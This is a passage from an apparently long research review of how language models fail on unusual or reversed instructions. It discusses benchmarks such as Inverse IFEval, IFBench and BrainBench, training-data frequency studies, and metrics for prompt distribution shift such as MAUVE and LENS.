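Some of these figures are doubtful. The first version of *Inverse IFEval* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3.1 a score of 0.00 on questions that ask for deliberately wrong answers, and the final version changed this to 28.7. The overall score stayed at 34.42, which is the correct average only with the old figure. With the new one, it should be about 39.7. The zero was probably an error, because the same model scored 26.16 on the Chinese versions of these questions.

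The labels for code and formatting may also be swapped. The overall scores add up only if the code column covers 41 English questions and the formatting column covers 99, but the dataset description reverses these numbers. DeepSeek-V3.1's 71.95 may therefore be its formatting score. Either way, the model scored far higher at overriding one of these habits than the other.

According to the team, training data seldom includes any of the eight types of instruction, yet Qwen3-235B without thinking scored between 22% and 85% on them. This range is hard to explain if models fail simply because such instructions are rare in training data. Perhaps the types with low scores are the rarest. Researchers could check this by counting each type in an open instruction-tuning dataset such as the one for Olmo 3.

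Language also affected some models' scores. Qwen3-235B with thinking scored 70.62% on the Chinese questions, 16 points more than on their English translations. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest this is because the model's developer is Chinese. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 also did better in Chinese, by almost 7 points, while the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, scored about 40% in both languages. Translation doesn't change the task, so the task's rarity can't explain these differences by itself.

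### Habit or difficulty?

Some of the errors the team published clearly come from habit. Doubao, ByteDance's own model, was told to answer five easy questions and get only one right, but it answered all five correctly. Claude Opus 4 had to choose the weight of an empty cup from four options, none of them correct. It worked out the right answer, 75 grams, and then chose 45 grams because that was a "reasonable middle value".

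Other errors look more like slips in a fiddly task. When asked for sentences with one, two and three typos, Claude put four in the third. It could evidently misspell words on request but miscounted them. The judge marks this answer wrong, just as it would a response with no typos, so the score combines counting errors with failures to override a trained habit.

Getting exactly five answers out of ten right also requires a plan and a running tally. A fair comparison would be to answer all ten correctly and put an asterisk after exactly five, which needs the same tally but no wrong answers. If a model fails at both, counting is the problem. If it fails only when it has to give wrong answers, the habit of answering correctly is the more likely cause. Most questions in *Inverse IFEval* have no matching conventional version, so the scores can't be used to calculate an accuracy gap between conventional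 and reversed instructions.

As a substitute, the team compared each model's rank on the new test with its rank on IFEval, an older test of ordinary instruction following. Qwen3-235B without thinking came fifth on IFEval but 13th on the new test, according to the paper's chart (15th according to its text). So a model can do well on one test and poorly on the other, but the tests differ in their tasks and marking as well as in how usual their instructions are.

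In another experiment, five models answered each question 32 times and the team kept the best answer. Four of the five then approached or passed 90%, from which the team concludes that the models are capable of following these instructions. This is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that follows an instruction only one time in ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts:

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97

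Marking errors also accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2% of bad answers, independently each time. A model that never followed the instruction would then have a 48% chance of passing at least once. The experiment still suggests that the models can do most of the tasks, but not that they can do them reliably.

### New constraints instead of reversed habits

IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints that a short program can check. It uses only 25 kinds of constraint, and by 2025 even some very small models scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that models had learned to satisfy these particular constraints rather than to follow instructions in general.

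Researchers mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) wrote 58 new kinds of constraint for a test called IFBench. Some were based on what users said they had tried with models, and others were written to cover skills such as counting and copying. The researchers added the constraints to real requests from a collection of chatbot conversations to make 300 prompts. A response passes only if it meets every constraint in its prompt. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, scored below 50%, while leading models generally scored above 80% on IFEval, an earlier test.

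The evidence that the tested instructions are rare in training data is better for Ai2's 58 new constraints than for *Inverse IFEval*. Developers have said that they train on IFEval's constraints. Nvidia, for example, combined them with artificial instructions to make training data for its Nemotron-4 340B model. Nobody could have done the same with the new constraints before Ai2 published them, although similar requests may well have appeared in training data.

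IFEval's constraints aren't typical requests, either. Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate this style of instruction with one that few users would give, to mention the word "abrakadabra" at least three times. Models can evidently learn to follow odd instructions when developers train them on similar ones. This fits the explanation that models fail on unusual instructions because their training data is skewed toward typical ones, and it suggests that success depends on how often an instruction appears in training, not on how strange it is.

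But the new constraints may simply be harder. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging ones, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. If a response has *d* statements and *q* questions, the model must end with

d = 2q

If a response must contain one question for every two statements, its total number of sentences must be a multiple of three, so adding one sentence to a correct response always breaks the rule. Hardly any responses would follow this rule by accident, whereas many would stay within a limit of ten sentences, which only an eleventh sentence would break.

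This constraint on statements and questions is both rare and hard, so a model's failure doesn't show whether rarity or difficulty is responsible. A request for two advantages for every disadvantage would be a useful comparison, because it requires the same ratio but is something a person choosing a flight might want. If a model can follow that request but fails with statements and questions, the arithmetic isn't the problem, although controlling the form of its sentences could still be harder for it.

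Difficulty seems to affect scores within IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter model from Ai2's Tülu 3 family scored 45.3% on counting constraints, 35.2% on formatting, 13.3% on sentences and 7.0% on words. All the constraints were new, so newness alone can't explain the differences.

Prompts with familiar constraints can also be hard enough to lower a score almost to the level of scores on IFBench. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) selected the 148 IFEval prompts on which GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-4.1 scored 87.2% on all of IFEval but only 58.1% on these prompts, which use the same 25 kinds of constraint.

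### How far the gap has closed

IFBench scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, added the test to its overall index of model ability in 2025 (Ai2, 2026) and removed it in mid-2026 because it no longer separated the leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Artificial Analysis still tests new models on IFBench. Grok 4.3 leads its *IFBench Benchmark* page at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. Grok 4.3 was already available in June, so no model listed there from the second half of 2026 has beaten it. Leading models now do about as well on the new constraints as their predecessors did on the old ones. Scores on the old constraints have also risen, and GPT-5 reached 93.5% in tests by Singhal and colleagues. The gap between the two tests has therefore shrunk from more than 30 points to perhaps ten, though these figures come from different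 models.

Progress on *Inverse IFEval* has been slower. The newest published scores appear to be on ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page, for models the company launched in February 2026 (*Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, 2026).

| Model | *Inverse IFEval* score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 79.6 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.4 |
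| GPT-5.2, high | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.3 |

The best score was about five points above o3's in the original study, and GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5 had. ByteDance helped create the test and ran it on its own models, but Google's models scored higher. There don't seem to be any published scores for models released in the second half of 2026, so it isn't clear whether current models still fail on a fifth of these questions.

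Developers can easily train on constraints like those in IFBench, which may explain the difference. A program can check the responses, and Ai2 released 29 further constraints for training along with the checking code. If developers trained on such constraints, the faster progress would fit both the skew explanation and the view that the constraints were hard and needed practice.

### Familiar problems with a changed condition

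Reasoning models sometimes replace an unusual condition in a problem with the usual one. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* with 164 altered problems. Of these, 34 came from AIME (a US mathematics competition for school students), 50 came from MATH500 (a collection of competition problems), and 80 were versions of well-known puzzles.

The researchers altered the mathematics problems by asking a language model for five unusual variants of each. A second model and a human expert kept only variants that were valid and solvable and had a different answer. Only 34 of the 450 AIME variants passed.

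In one of the puzzles, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the classic version. In another, the prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving disks between pegs. A model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

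Qwen3-32B in thinking mode got 72.79% of the original AIME problems right and 29.60% of the altered ones. This gap alone doesn't rule out the possibility that the altered problems were harder. The researchers also cut off the model's reasoning after a set number of tokens and made it answer immediately.

| Limit on reasoning (tokens) | Original AIME problems | Altered AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
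| 2,000 | 28.68 | 51.47 |
| 6,000 | 50.00 | 39.71 |
| 10,000 | 57.35 | 36.03 |
| No set limit | 72.79 | 29.60 |

When the model had little time to reason, it did much better on the altered problems than on the originals, so the altered problems can't have needed more work. As the limit on reasoning rose, the model improved on the originals and got worse on the altered problems. This is some of the clearest evidence that familiarity can harm accuracy even when the unfamiliar task is easier. Raising the limit had the same effects on MATH500, though there the altered problems were never easier than the originals.

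The answer key may contain errors. The second model in the filtering process, o4-mini, later solved only 19% of the altered AIME problems. A human expert reviewed every solution, but any remaining errors would make all models score too low on the altered set. However, such errors would not easily explain why the same model did worse with more reasoning.

Jang and colleagues also checked whether models took the changed condition into account. A judge model compared the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the question and a correct solution. On the puzzles, 96% of Qwen3-32B's responses in thinking mode took the condition into account, but only 38% of those were right. Without thinking, 84% took it into account, and 74% of those were right. In thinking mode, most responses took the unusual condition into account at first but later abandoned it.

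To see when this happened, the researchers compared each paragraph of reasoning with solutions to the original and altered problems. In reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, later paragraphs increasingly resembled the original problem's solution. Accuracy fell sharply only once about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to that solution.

To test whether the model was correcting what looked like mistakes, Jang and colleagues added statements that the problem contained no typos and that the model should follow the instructions. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.60% to between 36.03% and 42.65%, depending on the wording. That is a larger gain than Yan and colleagues got from a similar instruction, but it closes at most a third of the gap with accuracy on the original problems. Treating the alterations as mistakes explains part of the failure, and a tendency to reproduce the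 familiar solution probably explains much of the rest.

These problems resemble the second traveller's request more than most of *Inverse IFEval* does, because each puts one unusual condition into a familiar task. Jang and colleagues assume that the original solutions are common in training data, but they don't show it. The assumption is very likely true for famous puzzles and past competition problems, but a flight search has no single well-known solution for a model to repeat.

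### Everyday questions with an unexpected answer

*BrainBench*, the March 2026 collection that includes questions like the one about the car wash, covers a wider range of habits, with 100 questions in 20 categories. In one question, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres away, and the user asks whether to walk or sail. In another, the internet connection is down, and the user asks whether to search for help online or call the provider. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 39.7% (GPT-4o) and 80.3% (Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking).

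Scores again varied widely between categories. Models averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, perhaps because the classic examples, such as lily pads that double every day, are common in training data. They averaged 40% on questions about what someone can see from a particular position. Newer models did much better, with GPT-5.4 scoring 31 points higher than GPT-4o.

The author chose questions that most adults should answer in seconds, but didn't formally test this on people. The questions also aren't paired with ordinary versions, which would show whether models are less accurate on the unusual ones. Researchers could ask whether to walk or drive to a nearby dock to buy a ticket, and compare the answers with those to the boat question. A model that always advised walking would get every ticket question right and every boat question wrong.

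Scores by category are too uncertain to support more than a few conclusions, because each category has only five questions and a single question is worth 20 points. The paper describes ten runs per question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean only three runs per question. More runs would measure performance on each question more precisely, but they wouldn't make up for having so few questions.

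### Why thinking helps on some tests and hurts on others

On *Inverse IFEval*, thinking mode raised Qwen3-235B's score by 14 points in English and 27 in Chinese. A Doubao model that can switch between modes also did best with thinking. On *BrainBench*, thinking added only about three points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which could be chance because the test has only 100 questions. On Jang and colleagues' puzzles, thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 73% to 53% and Qwen3-32B's from 68% to 37%, but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

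The results by instruction type help reconcile these findings. For Qwen3-235B in English, thinking added 21 points on intentional typos, 36 on unusual formatting and 37 on deliberately wrong answers. On question correction, it lowered the score by 29 points, and by almost as much in Chinese. Thinking seems to help when a user openly asks for unusual output, but it can do harm when the prompt looks like an exam question, perhaps because developers train reasoning models on many problems with one fixed answer. Jang and colleagues also suspect reinforcement learning, but they didn't test which part of it might be responsible.

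Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model plan its response, check a draft against the instruction and recall relevant facts. They took these ideas from earlier work and didn't test them separately. The gains fit several explanations given earlier: the tasks are hard in themselves, the model leans toward the usual reading, or it starts on the wrong method.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by limiting what the model does before it answers. For example, they could have it copy out the unusual instruction and then answer immediately. If that alone recovered most of the gain, the model had probably been losing track of the instruction. If the model had to write a full draft and count the typos or wrong answers, the difficulty of the task would be the better explanation. Where a model's reasoning is visible, researchers could also look for the point where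 "at least two layovers" becomes "at most two".

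## Measuring how far test prompts lie from training data

Most of the studies described so far, including GroundCocoa, assume that their unusual tasks are rare in the training data. Researchers can check this by counting how often one kind of request appears in a body of text, which suits questions about a single rare task. They can also calculate the distance between a whole set of test prompts and a whole set of training prompts, which is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether today's users still resemble last year's.

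### Counting in an open corpus

Researchers count a kind of request by searching the corpus for phrases it would probably contain. Huang and colleagues did this to compare the artificial tasks they had added to pretraining data with tasks that occur there naturally. They wanted to know how often a model has to predict a number larger than one it has just read in pretraining, so they searched for sentences of the form "it has increased from x to" using infini-gram, a search tool for very large text collections. The result is a lower bound, because people describe increases in many other words.

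A search for travellers who want extra stops would be less reliable. Searching for "at least two layovers" would miss requests to "break the journey twice" and match requests to avoid every flight with at least two layovers. The count could be too low or too high, and someone would have to read a sample of the matches to find out which.

The size of the data is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) built an index of Dolma, an 11-terabyte open corpus from Ai2. Looking up 100 names took 20 hours with an ordinary text search and 20 minutes with the index. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted occurrences of about 10,000 terms in roughly two trillion tokens, in the order an OLMo model had trained on them. The count took about a day on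 900 processors and shows how often each term had appeared by any point in the model's training.

Even for open models, the easiest count to get may be inaccurate. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) treats its infini-gram counts as approximate because the tool mainly stores text as Llama 2 tokens, and other models split text differently. The study also gives no counts for Olmo 3 because infini-gram had no API for that model's data.

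A match also doesn't guarantee that a document could teach a model anything useful. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tried to count the documents that could help a model answer a trivia question. For a question about the city where Dante was born, their software counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. When the researchers read 300 of the matching documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Requests are harder to count than facts like this one, because no pair of names identifies a request for a longer journey.

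### From counts to accuracy

In an early study of this kind, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often each number appeared in its pretraining data and calculated

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

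For multiplication with two solved examples in the prompt, the gap between common and "rare" numbers was 77.6 points, though even the "rare" ones appeared millions of times. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000.

He and colleagues tested a newer open model, the largest OLMo 2, on nearly matched pairs of questions. "Is A married to B?" and "Is B married to A?" ask about the same fact, so the fact is equally rare in both. They picked couples in which one person appears at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other at most 1,000 times. The model recognised 70.9% of the marriages when the question began with the famous spouse and 45.0% when it began with the obscure one. For siblings, the figures were 78.6% and 67.5%. When both spouses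 were famous, the order made no significant difference.

He and colleagues suspect that writers usually put the famous person first, which would make the other order a rare wording of the same fact. But they didn't count how often each order appears, and their counts come from a version of Dolma that isn't exactly what OLMo 2 was trained on. They also asked only about true facts, and treated a fact as recognised if the model said yes to any of up to 36 versions of the question with different forms of the names. A model that tends to say yes whenever a question opens with a famous name would produce the same pattern. Asking about some false marriages as well would show whether this is happening.

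Frequency can also matter more at some stages of training than at others. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 models at 26 points during training on questions such as which of two countries is larger. The pretraining data mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more, so a model can often guess right by naming the country that appears more frequently in its training data.

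At each point, the researchers tried to predict the model's choice from how often the data had mentioned each option so far, the order of the options in the prompt, and the options' true values. They then removed one predictor at a time. If removing the mention counts made the predictions much worse, the model had probably been choosing the more familiar option.

After 9 billion tokens of training, the training-data counts were the most important predictor of the largest model's choices on 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included eight of the nine kinds that ask for the smaller value, for which the more familiar option is usually wrong. Later the order of the options mattered more, and on country size the true values became the most important predictor after about 400 billion tokens. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters also relied on familiarity only briefly, but then kept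 choosing by the order of the options and never came to rely mainly on the true values. A correlation with counts found early in training may therefore not hold at the end of training. Chan and colleagues also changed the frequencies in the training data of small models, but they point out that their results for OLMo 2 can't establish cause.

Common and rare items differ in more than frequency. Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so some of the 77.6-point gap probably reflects difficulty. Comparing 24 with 23 avoids most of this problem, and Razeghi and colleagues still found a difference of more than 20 points. Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts were simply harder by measuring how well people answered them. People did best on the rarest facts, but they had the relevant text in front of them, so the check shows how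 hard the answers are to find on a page, not how hard they are to remember. Kandpal and colleagues therefore also retrained a model without some of the relevant documents, which is a much better test of cause.

Comparisons between whole corpora have the same weakness. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models with 3.36 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens from a different collection of web text. The table shows their accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The middle column gives how surprising the test's words are, based on how often each appears in the collection.

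| Collection | Surprise (bits per word) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.65 |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.20 |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.77 |

Accuracy rises as the words become less surprising, as the skew explanation would predict, but not in proportion. The first two collections differ by 0.35 bits in surprise and about 3 points in accuracy, while the last two differ by only 0.10 bits but about 9 points. Something other than word frequency must explain much of the second difference in accuracy, perhaps the quality of the pages. Badhe and colleagues likewise treat low frequency as only part of what makes knowledge hard for models, alongside factors such as the knowledge's language, field and date.

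### When the training data is secret

When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders can count examples in an open corpus instead, as McCoy and colleagues did for cipher shifts. This assumes that the open corpus resembles the secret data, and Kandpal and colleagues provide some support for that. They ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five open collections and compared the rankings. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 among four of the collections and 0.87 to 0.91 between those four and the fifth, Wikipedia. A fact that is rare in one large collection is therefore usually rare in the others.

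This is reassuring for facts in pretraining data, but much less so for instructions in post-training data. Two developers could crawl much the same web and still train on very different requests, because each chooses its own mix of customer prompts, contractors' prompts and artificial ones.

If a model's weights are public, they contain some evidence about its data. Merullo and colleagues studied relations such as the one between a singer and a band. They looked for a simple formula that turns the model's internal representation of the singer into its representation of the band:

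band ≈ W · singer + b

Here W is a matrix and b is a list of constants, and both stay the same for every singer. The formula worked best for relations whose pairs often appear together in the training data, so the researchers could use how well it worked to estimate how often a name had appeared.

They fitted this estimator on OLMo, whose training data is open, and tested it on GPT-J without using what they knew about GPT-J's training data. About 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for estimates based on the model's output probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. Individual estimates could still be far off. The estimator put mentions of Princess Diana at 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and at 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. The true count was 27,094. The method also needs a relation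 with many known pairs, so nobody can yet use it to estimate how often travellers ask for more layovers.

A model's mistakes are weaker evidence of what its training data contains. He and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose training data is secret, also recognised facts more often when the famous name came first. They suggest that the same names are probably common in those models' data. That guess is reasonable, but using it as evidence that rarity causes the mistakes would be circular, because it was inferred from the mistakes.

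### Distances between two sets of prompts

Unlike counting, measuring the distance between two sets of prompts doesn't require researchers to know what they are looking for, so it is useful when users change in ways nobody predicted. Researchers can choose from several distances, but most of them would barely change if "under $1,000" became "over $1,000".

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model trained on one set of prompts predicts another. For a prompt with n tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

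perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and perfect prediction gives 1. Because the formula averages over tokens, one surprising word makes little difference. If "over" is 50 times less likely than "under" in a 20-token request, and the other 19 tokens are equally predictable in both versions, using "over" raises the perplexity by a factor of 50^(1/20), or about 22%. An unusual airport name could easily have a larger effect.

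*BLEU*, which began as a score for machine translation, measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. If pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in one text that also appear in the other, then

BLEU = length penalty · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score of a text that is shorter than the one it is compared with. "A flight with at least two layovers" and "a flight with at most two layovers" share six of seven words, four of six pairs, two of five triples and one of four four-word sequences, which gives a score of 0.49. "I want to stop twice or more on the way" means almost the same as the first request but shares no words with it, so it scores 0. BLEU therefore gives the opposite request a much higher similarity score than the paraphrase.

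Methods based on *embeddings* try to compare meanings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed a score of this kind to compare machine-written text with human writing, but it works for any two sets of texts. It sorts the embeddings from both sets into clusters and calculates what share of each set falls into each cluster. Call these shares P for the training prompts and Q for the test prompts. The next step is to mix them in different proportions λ:

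R = λ · P + (1 − λ) · Q

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far each set is from the mixture. For the training prompts, it is

KL(P | R) = Σ P(j) · log( P(j) / R(j) )

where the sum runs over all clusters j. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve, with the coordinates

exp(−c · KL(Q | R)) and exp(−c · KL(P | R))

MAUVE is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the shares are identical and close to 0 if the two sets hardly overlap. Comparing each set with a mixture keeps the divergences finite even when a cluster contains prompts from only one set.

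A MAUVE score has no fixed meaning because its scale depends on the constant c. Suppose training prompts are split 90 to 10 between two clusters and test prompts 50 to 50. For an equal mixture, the coordinates are 0.92 and 0.89 if c is 1, but 0.65 and 0.56 if c is 5. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same settings, and a baseline of randomly split prompts helps show what score to expect when there is no shift. MAUVE also doesn't measure differences within a cluster. If all flight requests fall into one cluster, reversing every price limit won't change the score.

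Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, measure how representative each text is. The *depth* of a text x is

D(x) = 2 − average cosine distance between x and the training texts

Cosine distance is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 2 for embeddings that point in opposite directions, so a text near the centre of the training set has a high depth. To compare two sets, draw a random training text X and a random test text Y. The score is the probability that X is no deeper than Y:

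Δ = Pr[ D(X) ≤ D(Y) ]

A score of 0.5 means the test texts are as central as the training texts, and a lower score means they tend to be outliers. Seegmiller and Preum compared two collections of 5,000 texts whose true score was 0.41. With samples of 500 from each, the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.009, so they recommend samples of that size.

The significance test detects only scores below 0.5. A test set containing only the most typical training prompts would score well above 0.5, so the significance test would not flag it. Test prompts can also be as far from the centre as the training prompts but in different directions, and so score about 0.5 despite a real shift.

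*Maximum mean discrepancy* compares average similarities. Researchers choose a function, called a kernel, that rates how similar two prompts are, and calculate

MMD² = average similarity within the training set + average similarity within the test set − 2 · average similarity between the sets

If the three averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the result is 0.18. If both sets came from the same distribution, it should be about 0. Researchers can shuffle the prompts between the two sets many times and recalculate to see how much of the result could be due to chance. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) credits kernel methods with making such tests possible for data with many dimensions. But the result depends on the kernel. If the kernel rates "over $1,000" and "under $1,000" as nearly identical, changing one to the other will hardly affect the result.

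Another approach is to train a classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts. Researchers mix equal numbers of both, train the classifier on part of the mixture and test it on the rest. If the two sets came from the same distribution, the classifier should do no better than chance on prompts it hasn't seen. Suppose it gets 58% right on 500 held-out prompts, half from each set. The standard error under pure guessing is

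√(0.5 · 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.0224

so 58% is 0.08 / 0.0224, or about 3.6 standard errors, above chance. Guessing would do this well only about once in 5,000 tries, so the prompts have almost certainly shifted.

Even if a classifier can tell test prompts from training prompts, the difference may not affect how well a model answers them. For example, the new prompts might begin with "please" more often. A harmful shift can also go undetected. Suppose 1% of test prompts are of a kind that never appears in the training data, while the other 99% are just like the training prompts. The best possible classifier would score only 50.5%, and researchers would need about 40,000 held-out prompts for that score to be two standard errors above chance. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that this kind of test is unsuitable for small datasets, because some of the data has to be set aside,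 and that it tends to miss real differences.

### A year of prompts, split by time, user and place

None of these distances depends on how well a model answers, so researchers have to measure answer quality as well as the shift to find out whether the shift does harm. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, April 2026) uses a framework called LENS to measure both.

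Their prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models. The people in it got free access to the models in exchange for letting researchers use their data. Seegmiller and Preum kept about 479,000 conversations that were classified as English, with only the first prompt and first response from each, and removed duplicate prompts. They then divided the data in three ways:

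- **Time:** 12 consecutive periods between April 2023 and May 2024, each with the same number of prompts, which they call months.
- **User group:** eight groups based on when people first used the service and how many prompts they sent per day, with internet addresses standing in for individual users.
- **Place:** nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

Each setting pairs training data from one part of WildChat with test prompts from another, such as training on data from Tokyo and testing on prompts from California. There are 192 settings: 64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places. The researchers instruction-tuned three base models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) on each of the 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. Each training set has 10,000 examples if it covers a time period or user group, and 5,000 if it covers a place.

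In every setting, the model was compared with one built on the same base model but trained on data from the test group. Both answered the same 100 test prompts, and for each prompt GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. The table shows averages across the three base models. The last row compares random samples of WildChat with each other, so it shows the values to expect when there is no shift.

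| Split | MAUVE | Depth score | BLEU | Lost (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44.4 | 37.1 | 15.9 |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87.2 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

Prompts shifted in each of the real splits by all three measures, and most between places. Perplexity was less informative. The published averages are all below 0.02, although a perplexity can't be lower than 1, so the researchers must have rescaled them. Prompts from a different user group had slightly lower perplexity than random ones. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts would have high perplexity.

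The researchers also compared typical training prompts with the test prompts least like them, using 30 pairs for each kind of split. Later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions. Heavy users often reused templates, while light users asked about a wider range of topics. They describe this comparison as exploratory.

### What the loss rates mean

In the abstract's phrase "large performance drops (73% average loss)", the 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model lost, averaged over all settings. A reader could easily mistake it for a fall in accuracy, but the judge never marked answers as right or wrong. A model could answer every question correctly and still lose every comparison because its answers were slightly less detailed.

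The effect of time is small. In the time settings, the models trained on older data lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, while two equally good models with the same share of ties would each have lost about 41%. Excluding ties, the models trained on older data lost about 54% of comparisons, compared with at least 98% for the user group and place settings.

Larger shifts did not always do more harm. User groups had shifted less than time periods by MAUVE, the depth score and BLEU, yet the model lost comparisons twice as often across user groups. It lost about as often across places, which had shifted far more. Training on Tokyo and testing on California gave a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time periods, but the model lost 77% of comparisons instead of 44%.

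Seegmiller and Preum find that shift and losses rise together within each kind of split. When the data is split by time, both increase as the gap between training and testing gets longer. But with a longer gap, the training data also tends to cover fewer months, so it may be less varied as well as older. Researchers could separate the effects of age and variety by training every model on a single month of data.

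Part of the contrast between time and the other splits comes from the comparison models. For a user group or place, the comparison model trained only on data from the test group, whereas for time it trained on every month up to and including the test month. When the test prompts came from month 7, for example, its 10,000 examples covered months 0 to 7, so only about 1,250 came from month 7. If the other model had trained on months 0 to 3, about half of the comparison model's data came from those same months. The two models in a time comparison were therefore much more alike, so one would expect a smaller difference between them.

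Repeated templates may have given the comparison models another advantage. The researchers removed duplicate prompts and kept the test prompts out of the comparison model's training data, but they don't describe separating the training and test data by user. One heavy user, or perhaps several, kept sending the same detailed instructions for writing a very short reply, each time with a different message to answer. Copies of this template could appear in both the training and test data for that group. The comparison model would then have been trained on almost the same task, with OpenAI's responses as examples, while the other model might not have been trained on it at all.

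A few enthusiasts may also have written many of the prompts from a given region. The published examples from Pennsylvania include one request for a script about a football coach's defeat and another for a script about a college team, and both could easily come from the same person. If so, the label "Pennsylvania" partly reflects a few users' hobbies. To check, researchers could train on prompts from some of a group's users and test on prompts from others.

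But templates probably can't explain everything. The loss rate varied little between user-group settings, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If templates were the main cause, models tested on light users' more varied prompts should have lost much less often.

Better training data in some groups can't explain the result either. The settings run in both directions, so each group's data trained both the shifted models and the comparison models. If one group had better examples, its models would also win on prompts from other groups, and the average loss rate would be near 50%. The judge's general habits also can't explain the result, because the same judge produced nearly even results for shifts in time.

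The win rates for user groups and places are still surprisingly low. Both models started from the same base and trained on thousands of OpenAI's responses to everyday prompts, so they should give answers of similar quality to many questions, yet the shifted model won less than 2% of the time. Near-copies in the training data, or another difference in how the researchers trained or tested the models, could explain this result. Until someone repeats the test with separate users, it would be risky to conclude that instruction following hardly transfers between groups of people.

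Language may account for part of the shift between places. One of the example prompts from Paris is in French, although the researchers had restricted the data to English. A single example doesn't show how common French prompts were, but if there were many, the Paris model would have had extra training in French, which would partly explain its advantage on Paris prompts.

The models' size and training data also limit the conclusions. Each model received instruction tuning on one narrow slice of users, whereas commercial developers can combine data from many countries, periods and kinds of user. The models also have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The largest of the three did no better than the others against user-group shifts, losing 89% of comparisons, but a doubling in size is weak evidence about models many times larger.

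LENS compares groups of people rather than kinds of request, which is its main limitation for cases like the traveller who wants more layovers. Someone in Tokyo and someone in California may both want a cheap direct flight, and their prompts can still differ in vocabulary, topic and style. For a more direct test, researchers could pick out requests in WildChat that go against what people usually want, write an ordinary version of each, and count similar requests in the tuning data. They could then check whether models follow the unusual versions less accurately, and whether the difference is largest for requests with the fewest similar examples.

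## Experiments that change the training data

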